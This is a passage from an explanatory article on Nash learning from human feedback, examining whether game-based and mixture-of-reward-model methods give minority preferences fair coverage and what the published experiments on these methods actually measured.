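Coverage still differs from proportionality. With a 90/10 split, the minority's response appears 25 per cent of the time with three players and about 44 per cent with ten. A user who sees all the draws may not mind, because one good response is enough, but someone who reads only one would often see a view that few people hold.

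These figures depend on what happens when players give identical responses. In the version for people with fixed rankings, a player gets no payoff for matching another player's response. Cai and Zheng's claim that their two-player game is the same as Nash learning holds only if identical responses split the payoff evenly. If a copy gets no payoff, the two-player game already gives the responses in the 51/49 example with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. Even splitting makes responses preferred by small groups less likely. With three players, two responses and even splitting, the minority's response appears only if more than a third of people prefer it. For a 60/40 split, it appears 20 per cent of the time.

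The guarantee weakens if the user sees fewer responses than the developer planned for. A model that achieves the best rate for k responses guarantees a win rate of only 1/(k + 1) when it gives one. For k = 9 this is 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for Nash learning, though the model's actual win rate may be higher. A developer must therefore decide in advance whether people will see one response or several. Users may not want to read nine responses, and Cai and Zheng acknowledge that an automatic system that chooses for them could make mistakes. A system that always chose the most popular response would undo the benefit for minorities.

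Training would also require more information than a table of pairwise shares, because the payoff depends on how many people prefer a response to several others at once. That number differs between the two populations of 99, even though their pairwise shares are the same. Cai and Zheng describe training methods with convergence guarantees but have not tested them on language models.

Coverage comes from requiring a response to beat all the others at once, and having more players is not enough to produce it. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues train a model against a population of opponents, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. According to Cai and Zheng, each player's payoff is the average of its win rates against its opponents. If all the opponents use the same strategy, this average equals the win rate against that strategy. The ordinary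 Nash learning strategy is therefore also an equilibrium of the larger game, apart from the effects of the penalty, and with a 51/49 split the minority still gets nothing.

### Learning which preferences go together

Other methods try to represent the groups directly. Some developers sort annotators by demographics or past judgements and fit a separate reward model to each group. Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that several of them developed. Without sorting annotators, it fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed pairwise shares. A system can then show one response for each reward model, combine the responses into a statement of common ground, or pick a reward model at random.

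Picking at random would give each view a proportional chance in the 51/49 example, since reward models that favour response 1 would have 51 per cent of the weight. But the two populations of 99 people have the same pairwise shares, so a set of reward models that matches one population's shares also matches the other's. A set modelled on one population would give D 39 per cent of the time, while a set modelled on the other would never give it. Matching the shares therefore preserves some division of opinion, but not necessarily the one that exists in the population.

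Asking each person two questions would help distinguish the two populations, because 39 of the 99 people in the first prefer D to both A and B, while only six do in the second. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also provide this information. Developers often already have several judgements from the same annotator, but when they pool everything into one table, they lose track of which judgements came from the same person.

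A developer could also adapt the model to each user, which would make a single lottery for the whole population unnecessary. Existing methods estimate a user's preferences from a handful of judgements by assuming that people differ in only a few ways. Adapting the model could give people in the minority what they want, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it may reinforce users' existing views and narrow the range of information they see.

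### What experiments have measured

The first version of Liu and colleagues' paper included an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, but it did not measure diversity. The team trained the model on 2,048 prompts with their own algorithm for Nash learning. They compared it with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF, and with Online-IPO, another algorithm that aims for the Nash equilibrium. They then tested all three on 512 other prompts:

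| Model | Average reward | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.386 | – |
| PPO | −0.124 | 57.4% |
| Online-IPO | −0.148 | 59.8% |
| New algorithm | −0.100 | 60.55% |

A response won if it got a higher reward score than the other model's response, so the results measure only how well the models scored on a reward model. In a direct comparison, the new algorithm beat PPO on 49.0 per cent of prompts and lost on 50.8 per cent. With 512 prompts, this difference could easily be due to chance.

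The experiment could not have tested the claim about mixing even if the team had counted distinct responses. The team had no suitable preference model, so they calculated the pairwise shares from reward scores using the Bradley–Terry formula. With such preferences, Nash learning and reward maximisation lead to the same single response for each prompt, unless there is a tie for the top score. The penalty strength also differed, at 0.15 for the new algorithm and 0.01 for PPO, so any difference in variety might have come from the penalty instead of the game. The current version of the paper omits the experiment and reports only simulations of how often a winner exists.

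Wu and colleagues claim that their method provides "improved coverage of diverse preference structures". They report that it consistently outperforms existing Nash learning methods on instruction-following tests, including when annotators have different preferences. Such results can show that a model satisfies a mixed set of judges better on average, but not how often each group of judges gets a response it favours, since a model can raise its average score by serving the largest group better.

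A direct test would need prompts on which researchers know how opinion divides and which views each person holds. They would train one model with Nash learning and another with a reward, using the same data and penalties of comparable effect. They would then draw many responses to each prompt, sort them by the opinion they express and compare the frequencies with the population. Sorting by opinion matters because a measure based on wording would count three different responses in the lottery for the 99 people, although all three give the same answer about the park.
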